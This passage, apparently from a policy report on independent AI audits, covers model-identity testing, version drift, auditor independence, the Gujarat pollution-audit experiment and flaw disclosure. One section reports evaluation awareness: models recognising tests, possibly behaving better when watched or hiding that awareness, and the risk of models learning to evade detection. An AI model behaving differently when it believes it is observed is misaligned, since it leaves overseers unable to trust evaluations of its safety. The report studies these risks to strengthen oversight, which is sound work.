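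Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes or repeat the test. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but also want to protect the criteria against gaming. One compromise is to publish the scoring rules and some sample questions, have a second auditor inspect the rest, and release each set once it is no longer in use. Even a description of the method can reveal a lot, as IBM showed when it rebuilt the *Gender Shades* photographs. Secrecy matters most if the auditor plans to use the questions again. After a one-off audit of a system already on sale, the auditor has little reason to withhold them.

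### Checking which model is answering

An auditor can also test statistically whether two sets of answers come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download these models, so the auditor can run the original and collect reference answers. The auditor then sends the same prompts to the seller and counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same word fragment. The measure of difference is

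average match within the reference answers + average match within the seller's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large a result chance could produce by shuffling the two sets together many times and recalculating the result each time.

In simulations, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then checked 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's original models. At the 5% significance level they used in the simulations, the test would flag only one or two by chance. A difference doesn't prove fraud or poor quality, because a seller may have stored the model at lower numerical precision to save money or added a hidden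 watermark to its text.

An outside auditor of a closed model such as GPT-5.6 has no original copy of the model to run. The best substitute is a set of answers saved during the audit. The auditor could compare these with answers obtained through a customer's account on the same day, which could show whether the auditor had received a special version, and with later answers, which could show whether the model had changed.

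The test is much weaker if a company swaps only some of the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test could not distinguish a 20% swap from no swap. It also found that differences in the software used to run a model could produce false results.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to solve both problems. It first adjusts for differences that affect all of a seller's answers, such as a setting that makes them more random, then counts the answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to give. Its false-alarm rate was below 7% on all 26 honest services tested. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for under $0.16 in access charges.

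The other three settings all involved replacing a model with its immediate predecessor, and in one of them the method detected nothing. This is an important weakness for auditors, who often need to tell one version of a model from the next. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently during an audit even if its maker did not instruct it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models can tell tests from real use well above chance, and that newer models are generally better at it. The study measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they then change their behaviour. A model that does change its behaviour might act better in response to signs that it is being observed, or worse in response to signs that its actions have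 no real consequences.

One way some evaluators have dealt with this is to withhold results. In October 2025 Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said the model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the results to represent real situations. The explanation was candid, but readers had no figures to judge for themselves.

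In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*, which lists its assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing Anthropic, describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluations were unreliable. A refusal of this kind does not show that the model is either safe or dangerous.

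Most evaluators publish their results with a warning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) reports that the UK's AISI found no confirmed case of the model spontaneously sabotaging safety research. The model showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of the runs that tested for spontaneous sabotage, and in 9% of runs that began with sabotage already under way. AISI was therefore less confident that the low sabotage rates would carry over to real use.

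Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It warned that the lower rate might not be an improvement, since the model could be noticing tests just as often but mentioning them less. METR similarly said that if future models show far fewer faults, they may have learned to evade detection, and it thinks ordinary testing before release can't rule this out.

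A model's behaviour can also depend on who is asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people they took for AI lab employees. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

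Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both tests and samples of real use. Tests can create rare and dangerous situations that may not come up in ordinary use for months, and records of real use can show whether the model behaves the same way as it does in tests. An auditor who relies on tests should at least publish how often the model mentioned being tested, and whether the results differed in those runs.

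### An update two weeks later

Auditors sometimes test a version that is never released. Apollo's list includes an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and "near-final" versions of several OpenAI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that its results are for the released version unless it states otherwise, but that for many tests of dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score from any snapshot. This is a cautious way to judge danger, but the score may come from a version other than the released one.

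Even if the auditor tests the right version, the result can soon go out of date. Suppose an auditor sends 300 private dangerous requests to version A of a chatbot on 1 March. Version A refuses them all, which again puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1%. The auditor also saves 250 answers to harmless prompts. On 15 March the company replaces version A with version B, which it has trained to stop refusing innocent medical questions.

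The result is still true of version A, but customers now use version B. If the company doesn't announce the update, the auditor can check for a change by comparing 250 new answers with the saved ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test detected even light retraining of a small model more than half the time. The test would probably miss the update if the company gave version B to only a tenth of its users at first.

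After detecting a change, the auditor has to repeat the dangerous requests to find out whether version B is less safe. Suppose version B complies with six of the 300 requests and version A complied with none. If the two versions were equally likely to fail, all six failures would come from version B only about 1.5% of the time, so the update probably weakened the safeguards.

If version B refuses all 300 requests, the auditor can report the same 1% limit for it. But the auditor can't pool the two runs to claim a limit of 0.5% from 600 refusals, because the runs tested different models. The refusals would also be much weaker evidence if the company had seen the requests after the first audit.

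Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state validity conditions, the circumstances in which the conclusion holds, and to withdraw it automatically when one of them changes. These conditions could include the model, its filters and the company's standing instructions to it. The conclusion may lapse almost at once if the conditions cover every small software change, but if they mention only the product's name, the company could replace the model without triggering a new audit. A hiring tool's results can also change because different people apply, even if nobody changes the software.

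To keep audit conclusions current, Brundage and colleagues propose periodically reviewing slow-changing things, such as governance, in depth, automatically monitoring things that change quickly, and adding reviews after a new release or serious incident. METR ran risk assessment exercises from February to March 2026 and again from August to October. Between the two, according to Apollo's list, OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Meta published one for Muse Spark. Periodic reviews alone would leave such releases unexamined for months.

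*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic check for whether a model has changed. The check requests a single word fragment and compares the model's log-probabilities over time. Existing methods are too expensive to run regularly on many services. This one costs a thousandth as much and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it works only if the company shows log-probabilities, and it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

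Frequent checks also produce false alarms, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) weighs these against the risk of missing real changes. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more small updates.

Full reviews after every release are harder to arrange. OpenAI published system cards for four models between 5 February and 9 July 2026, at intervals of four, seven and eleven weeks. Auditing all four at the lowest assurance level would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, based on a rough estimate by Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI could easily afford this, but even at that level an audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so some would finish after the next model was released. Chiodo adds that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the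 development team, and there may not be enough qualified people.

Companies may also put off repairing a fault if every repair invalidates their audit. A workable system would let urgent safety fixes go out at once, mark the affected findings as awaiting a retest, and have the auditor repeat the cheapest relevant tests within days. The auditor could then reserve deeper review for changes that appear important, based on those tests or the company's own description of the update.

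## Who chooses, pays and can overrule the auditor

An auditor with good access, a sound test and the right version of the system may still have reasons to go easy on the company. Companies that signed a White House accord in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, though the accord doesn't say who qualifies. Independence has at least six parts:

- selection: who picks the auditor, and who can drop it
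- payment: who pays, and whether the amount depends on the result
- scope: who decides what the auditor examines
- publication: who can delay, edit or block the report
- other business: what else the auditor sells to the company, or owns in it
- staff: whether people move between the auditor and the company

An auditor can have some of these and lack others. The *Gender Shades* researchers controlled the scope and publication of their audit, but one of them had joined an audited company by the time the paper appeared. The researchers pymetrics paid could publish their study, but the company had helped frame the questions, as Raji and colleagues point out. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and announced the results through its own public relations staff.

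METR publishes its own risk assessments, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each kept some control over the text. METR also needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their next models.

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it gains when the industry grows. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

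Investments are harder to classify. Epoch AI, a research group that evaluates models, does paid work for partners and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, according to its *Support Us* page. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data agreements with industry. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but that rule alone wouldn't cover shares in the firms that make that company's chips.

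### Does the company's money bias the result?

The case against letting companies hire their own auditors depends on four premises, and the evidence for them varies:

1. The company chooses the auditor and can choose another next time. This is normal in commissioned audits, and in many industries it is also normal when the law requires the audit.
2. The company wants a favourable report. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the example of banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which could take a package of securities to a second rating agency if the first refused it a top rating. But a company that plans to keep the report private, and wants to find faults before release, may prefer a harsh auditor.
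3. Auditors expect leniency to bring them more work. Raji and colleagues cite research in which vehicle owners were less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars.
4. An auditor can shade the result with little risk that anyone will notice. An AI auditor has plenty of room to do this, for example by choosing an easy test, stopping early or calling a serious fault minor.

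If all four hold, strict auditors lose business to lenient ones. This can happen without anyone lying, because an auditor may give a valued client the benefit of the doubt.

The company's power to choose its auditor matters more than the fee it pays. An evaluator that charges nothing is under the same pressure as a paid one if it needs the company's permission to test the next model. A fee does much less harm if someone other than the company assigns the auditor and sets the amount in advance.

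Selling other services makes the conflict worse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, which overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues also cite a study in which emissions-testing stations with more to sell car owners were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Familiarity has a similar effect. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Most of this research compares auditors who already worked under different arrangements, so other differences between them could explain some of the results. An experiment in India avoided much of that problem.

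### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator in the industrial state of Gujarat in western India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

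As safeguards, the system required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

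The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
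- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 55.7% of back-check readings were within the limits, and the share of auditors' readings within the limits was 28.8 percentage points higher.

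The new rules reduced this excess by 23.4 points, and

23.4 / 28.8 ≈ 0.81,

so they removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change, because some firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. (A stricter comparison of the same firms, which allowed for the plants' actual pollution, pointed the same way but wasn't statistically significant.)

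About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and air pollution hardly changed. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

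The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below 1.5 times the limit. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank it to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the rules made auditors more truthful than of how much the rules reduced pollution.

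The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise back-check. These are hints that the bonus and the back-checks mattered, but neither result comes from a randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on each other, because without back-checks an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent the readings.

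### From smokestacks to models

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could sample the same pipe and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two teams could similarly measure a hiring tool's impact ratio, or a chatbot's refusals on a fixed set of requests, if both had the same version. A judgement that a company's safeguards make catastrophe very unlikely can't be checked this way. Two honest teams may disagree, and a bonus for matching the second team might reward auditors for guessing its opinion.

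Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the experiment's plants, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Many of them focus on particular risks, so random assignment could send biosecurity experts to judge a model's hacking ability.

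Back-checks are also a weaker threat to an auditor with few clients. If inspectors repeat a random 20% of audits, an auditor who does 20 a year has a 99% chance of facing at least one check. For an auditor who does two, the chance is

1 − 0.8² = 0.36,

or 36%. Inspectors would have to repeat a much larger share of frontier audits to have the same effect.

The plants in Gujarat also had less freedom to refuse an audit than most AI companies have. A plant that filed no audit risked closure, although around 30% of plants in the experiment still filed none in a given year. Most AI companies can turn down an auditor they dislike, and few face a regulator that will act on a bad report.

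The Gujarat results therefore carry over best to routine, legally required audits that produce a number someone else can check, such as audits of hiring tools. For frontier models, the results support the worry about company-chosen auditors but don't show that a similar scheme would work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes time, which would suit frontier companies.

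### Who tests frontier models

Companies still do most of the published testing of frontier models themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. About 166 were external, or just over two per card, and the same outside evaluators appear repeatedly across developers. Some of these evaluators receive money from the developers they help to assess.

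The rest of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may therefore depend heavily on one foundation.

These figures show who did the testing but not how good it was. A quick check and a month of expert work each count as one evaluation, and the study could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Developer funding is a reason to check a result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong.

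Opinions that evaluators share with the companies they assess are harder to trace than financial ties. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies, and that many in both groups belong to the same social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways. Evaluators with no financial conflict could still overlook the same problems as the people they assess.

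### Why companies want to choose

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's members, who are leading AI developers, use outside assessors. It gives three main arguments for letting the developer decide whom to bring in and when.

The first is skill, because few people can both draw out a model's full abilities and judge whether its answers would help someone make a biological weapon. Assessors' methods also vary in quality, so the developer needs to choose assessors carefully. The second is security, because assessors may handle models with fewer safeguards than the released version. The forum wants assessors to prove, before they get access, that they can protect what they see, and to receive only the minimum they need. The third is timing. A review of test methods is most useful early, while the developer can still change them, and an outside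 body might not know when that is.

These are good reasons to exclude unqualified assessors, but they don't justify letting the developer choose among the qualified ones. An outside body could keep a list of assessors who have passed skill and security checks, assign one to each developer for a year or more, and let the developer decide when to call on that assessor. The developer could object to an assessor for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor.

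The forum's argument is stronger for what it calls supplementation, where outside experts help the company design its own tests. These experts are closer to temporary staff than to auditors, so the company should be free to hire whomever it likes, as long as it doesn't present their work as an independent audit. The forum lists independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment and calls for "sustainable funding models", but doesn't say who should pay.

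### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed contracts | Readers can see a conflict | The auditor's incentives |
| Recusal and cooling-off periods | Individuals have less to gain from pleasing the company | The firm's wish for repeat business |
| Pooled or public funding | The company no longer pays the auditor directly | Company influence, if it still chooses the auditor |
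| Accreditation | Auditors must meet a minimum standard of skill | Skilled auditors' reasons to be lenient |
| Inspection of auditors | Bad audits are more likely to come to light | Faults that inspectors also miss |

Disclosing audit contracts is the easiest remedy and could start immediately. But readers who learn that the company chose and paid the auditor still can't tell how much to discount the audit's findings.

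*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work, covering access, recusal and pay that depends on the result. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a recusal rule that would keep people off an assessment if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company. They would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they assess.

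A cooling-off period is the minimum time a person must wait between working for a company and auditing it, or between auditing a company and working for it. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. The evidence Raji and colleagues review doesn't cover cooling-off periods, and it is mixed on the related practice of rotating auditors, who lose useful knowledge when they leave a client. Frontier AI has few experts, so a sensible rule would bar people from assessing their former employer for a year but let them assess its competitors.

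Pooled funding comes closest to the Gujarat scheme. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic funding is unpredictable and too small. A voluntary fund still depends on its donors. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss a member, but the board relies on Meta to top up the trust.

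Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law requiring companies to pay. A fund administrator would choose the evaluator, and the company could object only to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Evaluators would receive their fees as they completed the work, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more failures. If the company disputed a finding, a second team would review it, and any remaining disagreement would stay on the record. An arbitrator would make the final decision in disputes over access.

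Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the bodies in this plan don't exist yet. The researchers all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have a stake in how such work is funded. Paying evaluators from taxes would remove the companies' control over the budget, but a government could cut the money or cap salaries at levels too low to attract experts.

Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, and there is a good case for training auditors, but neither gives a competent auditor a reason to upset a client. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the 2022 survey of the field, recommended formal evaluation of auditors and perhaps accreditation. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every scheme they examined where the audited company chose and paid a third-party auditor. But Gujarat's auditors were certified, and the American government had officially designated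 the agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities. The evidence for training comes from food inspection. In one study, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

Inspection can improve audits because auditors know that someone may repeat their work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit public companies. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which auditors whom the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, and another in which inspections led weaker firms to leave the market. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check a random sample of evaluations, all high-stakes evaluations, and any that attract credible complaints.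 They also suggest adding test cases to evaluators' routine work, without telling evaluators which cases are real.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000. If a second team repeated one in five of these audits at the same cost, the average cost per audit would rise by $60,000 to $120,000. Frontier companies can afford that, but the second team would need the same access as the first, and every extra team increases the risk of a leak.

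Inspection and disclosed contracts are probably the best first steps for frontier AI, because both can work while companies still choose and pay their auditors. Where a law already requires an audit and there are enough qualified auditors, the evidence from Gujarat supports going further by assigning auditors and paying them fixed fees from a common pool.

### What the auditor should disclose

Readers learn very little from the word "independent" on a report's cover. They need to know who chose the auditor, who set the scope, whether the company could edit or block the report, who paid and how much, and what share of the auditor's annual income that was. The share matters because a fee of $400,000 is trivial for a large consultancy but could keep a small non-profit running for months. The report should also disclose any other contracts with the company, shares in it or free computing credits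 from it, any jobs that audit team members recently held or have agreed to take there, and the name of anyone who inspects the auditor's work.

An auditor can disclose all of this in a few lines, as in this invented example: "The company chose us from two bidders and paid $400,000, which is 30% of our income this year. It excluded model theft from the scope. It requested four redactions and we accepted three. One of our five testers worked at the company until March." Readers would then know that the lack of findings about theft isn't evidence that the model is secure against it.

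## Who is told the results, when, and with what names

An auditor with an adverse finding has to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait before telling anyone else, and whether to name the company. Security researchers have faced the same decisions for about 30 years. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company first, give it a fixed time to respond, and then publish.

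### How security researchers disclose a flaw

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies handle software flaws, divides the process into six stages:

1. Discovery: a researcher finds the flaw.
2. Reporting: the researcher privately tells the company that makes the software, with enough detail to reproduce the problem.
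3. Validation and prioritisation: the company checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remediation: the company builds and tests a repair, usually a software patch.
5. Public awareness: the company, the researcher or both publish the flaw and the repair.
6. Deployment: customers install the repair.

Reporting a flaw privately protects customers, because criminals could use a published flaw before a repair exists. The company checks the report so that nobody acts on a false alarm. A deadline stops the company from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely, and customers learn from the publication that they need to install the repair. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how researchers at Google found an attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published their findings once the standard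 90 days had passed.

A flaw may become known before the period of secrecy, or embargo, ends. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of the flaw and the embargo gets longer, and that someone else can find the same flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to move faster. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in if the company doesn't reply, if it disagrees with the researcher, or if the flaw affects many companies.

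### The *Gender Shades* timetable

The *Gender Shades* researchers followed a similar procedure for their findings about gender classifiers. Raji and Buolamwini later called it "coordinated bias disclosure".

| Date | What happened | What it protected |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | The researchers tested the three products and recorded the results | The evidence, in case a company changed its product and disputed the test |
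| 19 December 2017 | They sent the paper, without company names, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii | The companies, from a surprise and from having their results shown to rivals |
| 9 February 2018 | *The New York Times* reported the results and linked to the paper, which now named the companies | Customers and the people the products misclassified |
| February 2018 | Buolamwini presented IBM's results for its updated product alongside the original findings | IBM and readers, from an out-of-date account |

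The companies had 52 days between the private warning and the *Times* article, and none had released a new version by then. Naming a product with a software flaw before a repair exists can help attackers, but a gender classifier's errors do harm without anyone exploiting them. Developers who know about the errors can stop using the product or check its answers, so an embargo on a bias finding mostly benefits the company. The best reason for one is to let the company point out mistakes in the audit, and a few weeks should usually be enough for that.

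An auditor who presents a company's reply should say whether anyone has checked it. IBM reported a far lower error rate for its updated classifier than Raji and Buolamwini later measured.

Advance notice also gives a hostile company time to consult its lawyers. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and that Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch. Those disputes concerned how the researchers collected data, so they don't show that giving notice is dangerous in itself. They are still a good reason to take legal advice and store the evidence safely before giving notice.

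### Where the comparison with software fails

Most software flaws have a fairly clear fix, but Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing an AI model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. The fault may also return in a later version, so they want companies to keep the examples from each accepted report and retest them periodically.

Fixes are easier to deploy for a model that people use over the internet, because the company can change it for everyone at once. But customers often can't see which version they are using, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the fault once the old version is gone.

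People may also disagree about whether there is a fault at all. Every model makes some mistakes, so telling the maker of a spam filter that it missed one email is much less useful than reporting an easy way to get any email past it. A bias finding needs enough examples to show a pattern, and they must be chosen fairly, because an unrepresentative sample can make a fair model look biased. Even then, a company can reject a sound report by claiming that its private data show otherwise.

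Cattell and colleagues propose that each company publish its model's purpose and known limits. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that description. If the company rejected a report, the person who sent it could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data without releasing it.

The weakness of this plan is that the company writes the standard. Cattell and colleagues say that the developer Mistral described one model, meant for other companies to build on, so sparsely that many complaints would be excluded. They would therefore extend a model's description to cover any use that becomes common, even if the developer never planned for it. They don't say how common a use would have to be.

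### Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI

Many AI companies offer no suitable way to report a flaw. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that dealt with AI flaws usually accepted reports of ways to copy a model (90%), but seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model (17%). Yet most of the public incidents that the researchers compared with the policies concerned harmful content. Someone who discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice may therefore have more trouble reporting it than someone who discovers a way to copy the chatbot's model.

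Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways of sharing reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In a 2025 paper, Shayne Longpre and others defined flaws to include safety problems and other unwanted effects as well as security holes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then built a reporting website around these ideas (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

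Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Only two forms, from CERT/CC and Google, asked whether the person reporting the flaw had already made it public or soon would, although the people who handle reports said they needed this information to set priorities. The survey also found little evidence that AI developers told competitors about flaws their models might share.

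The FLARE-AI website begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the website doesn't accept the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

Otherwise, the person fills in at least six fields, and the website produces a standard report that other organisations' software can read. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version as well as its name, and whether the person reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. The person can keep the report or choose which developers, agencies and databases receive it.

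A shared format matters because one flaw can affect dozens of products built on the same model. Carnegie Mellon University explains that CERT/CC can receive a report from the website, contact other companies whose products may have the same flaw, and give the flaw a public identification number. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how developers could subscribe to relevant reports. Meta, for instance, would automatically receive any tagged "Llama 3.3".

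Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. A developer that only needs to check its own model should usually get a description of the weakness and a few test cases, not every successful attack. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and their website doesn't store reports. They have not yet measured whether the website leads to more reports or faster repairs.

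*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer should receive other companies' safety information only if it contributes its own. This would give companies a reason to share, but it would exclude some developers that badly need the information. An exception for urgent flaws would make sense, since the customers of a company that doesn't share are as exposed as anyone else's.

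### The case for naming the company

The case for publishing adverse findings with the company's name is that outsiders can act only on what they know, that companies care how outsiders act, and that publication does more good than harm.

Outsiders can act only on what they know. A hospital can't avoid a faulty diagnostic tool if the auditor calls its maker "Company B". Secrecy also makes it hard to check the auditor's work. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found confidentiality kept other researchers and campaign groups from verifying audits by the accounting firm PwC.

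But a regulator can act on a confidential report, and members of the public may misunderstand a published one. For example, an analysis of restaurant hygiene grading in ten jurisdictions found that inspectors gave inconsistent grades and that grades had become inflated. A diner who saw a good grade in the window therefore knew less about the kitchen than the grade suggested.

Whether companies care how outsiders act depends on who the outsiders are. Shares in the drug company SuperGen fell sharply after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revealed that the company had overstated a cancer drug's safety and effectiveness.

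One study found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when inspection results had to be public, but other studies found similar schemes ineffective. The favourable result may not carry over to AI, because diners can go to another restaurant, while job applicants don't choose the software that screens them. Publishing a fault in that software puts pressure on its maker only if employers, regulators, courts or journalists act on it. The companies named in *Gender Shades* did improve their products, though the audit may not have been the only reason.

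It is less clear that the gains from publishing results exceed the harms. A mistaken finding can damage an innocent company, and publication can distract people from bigger problems. The restaurant grades, for example, took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. Some findings would also be dangerous to publish.

Companies may also refuse to let auditors in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies would each accept a confidential audit that finds ten faults, and would repair 60% of them. That makes 60 repairs. If publication raised the repair rate to 80% but some companies refused the audit, the number of companies that would still have to accept for publication to do as well is

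60 / (10 × 0.8) = 7.5.

Publication would thus lead to more repairs if at least eight of the ten companies accepted, and to fewer otherwise. This comparison leaves out the benefit to customers, who could avoid unrepaired faults.

The risk of refusal applies mainly to commissioned audits. A mandated audit is a legal duty, and a company can make an uninvited audit harder but can't refuse it. Uninvited auditors should therefore normally publish their results and name the company, after giving it a chance to correct errors. In a commissioned audit, the auditor and the company should agree on the terms of publication before testing starts. Otherwise the company will decide what to allow after learning whether the results are embarrassing.

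### Between secrecy and full publication

An auditor can also publish part of the results, publish them later, or give different readers different versions.

| Form | What readers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | A short account for the public and the full report for the board or regulator | The summary may leave out or soften the worst finding |
| Redaction | The report with sensitive passages blacked out | A company may hide embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones |
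| Access on request | The report, for people with an approved reason to read it | Someone has to decide who qualifies, and readers may have to promise silence |
| Delayed publication | Faults that the company has not repaired by a deadline | Customers remain exposed in the meantime without knowing it |
| Public register | A list of audits, with at least a summary of each result | A company may leave out an audit if nobody can make it register |

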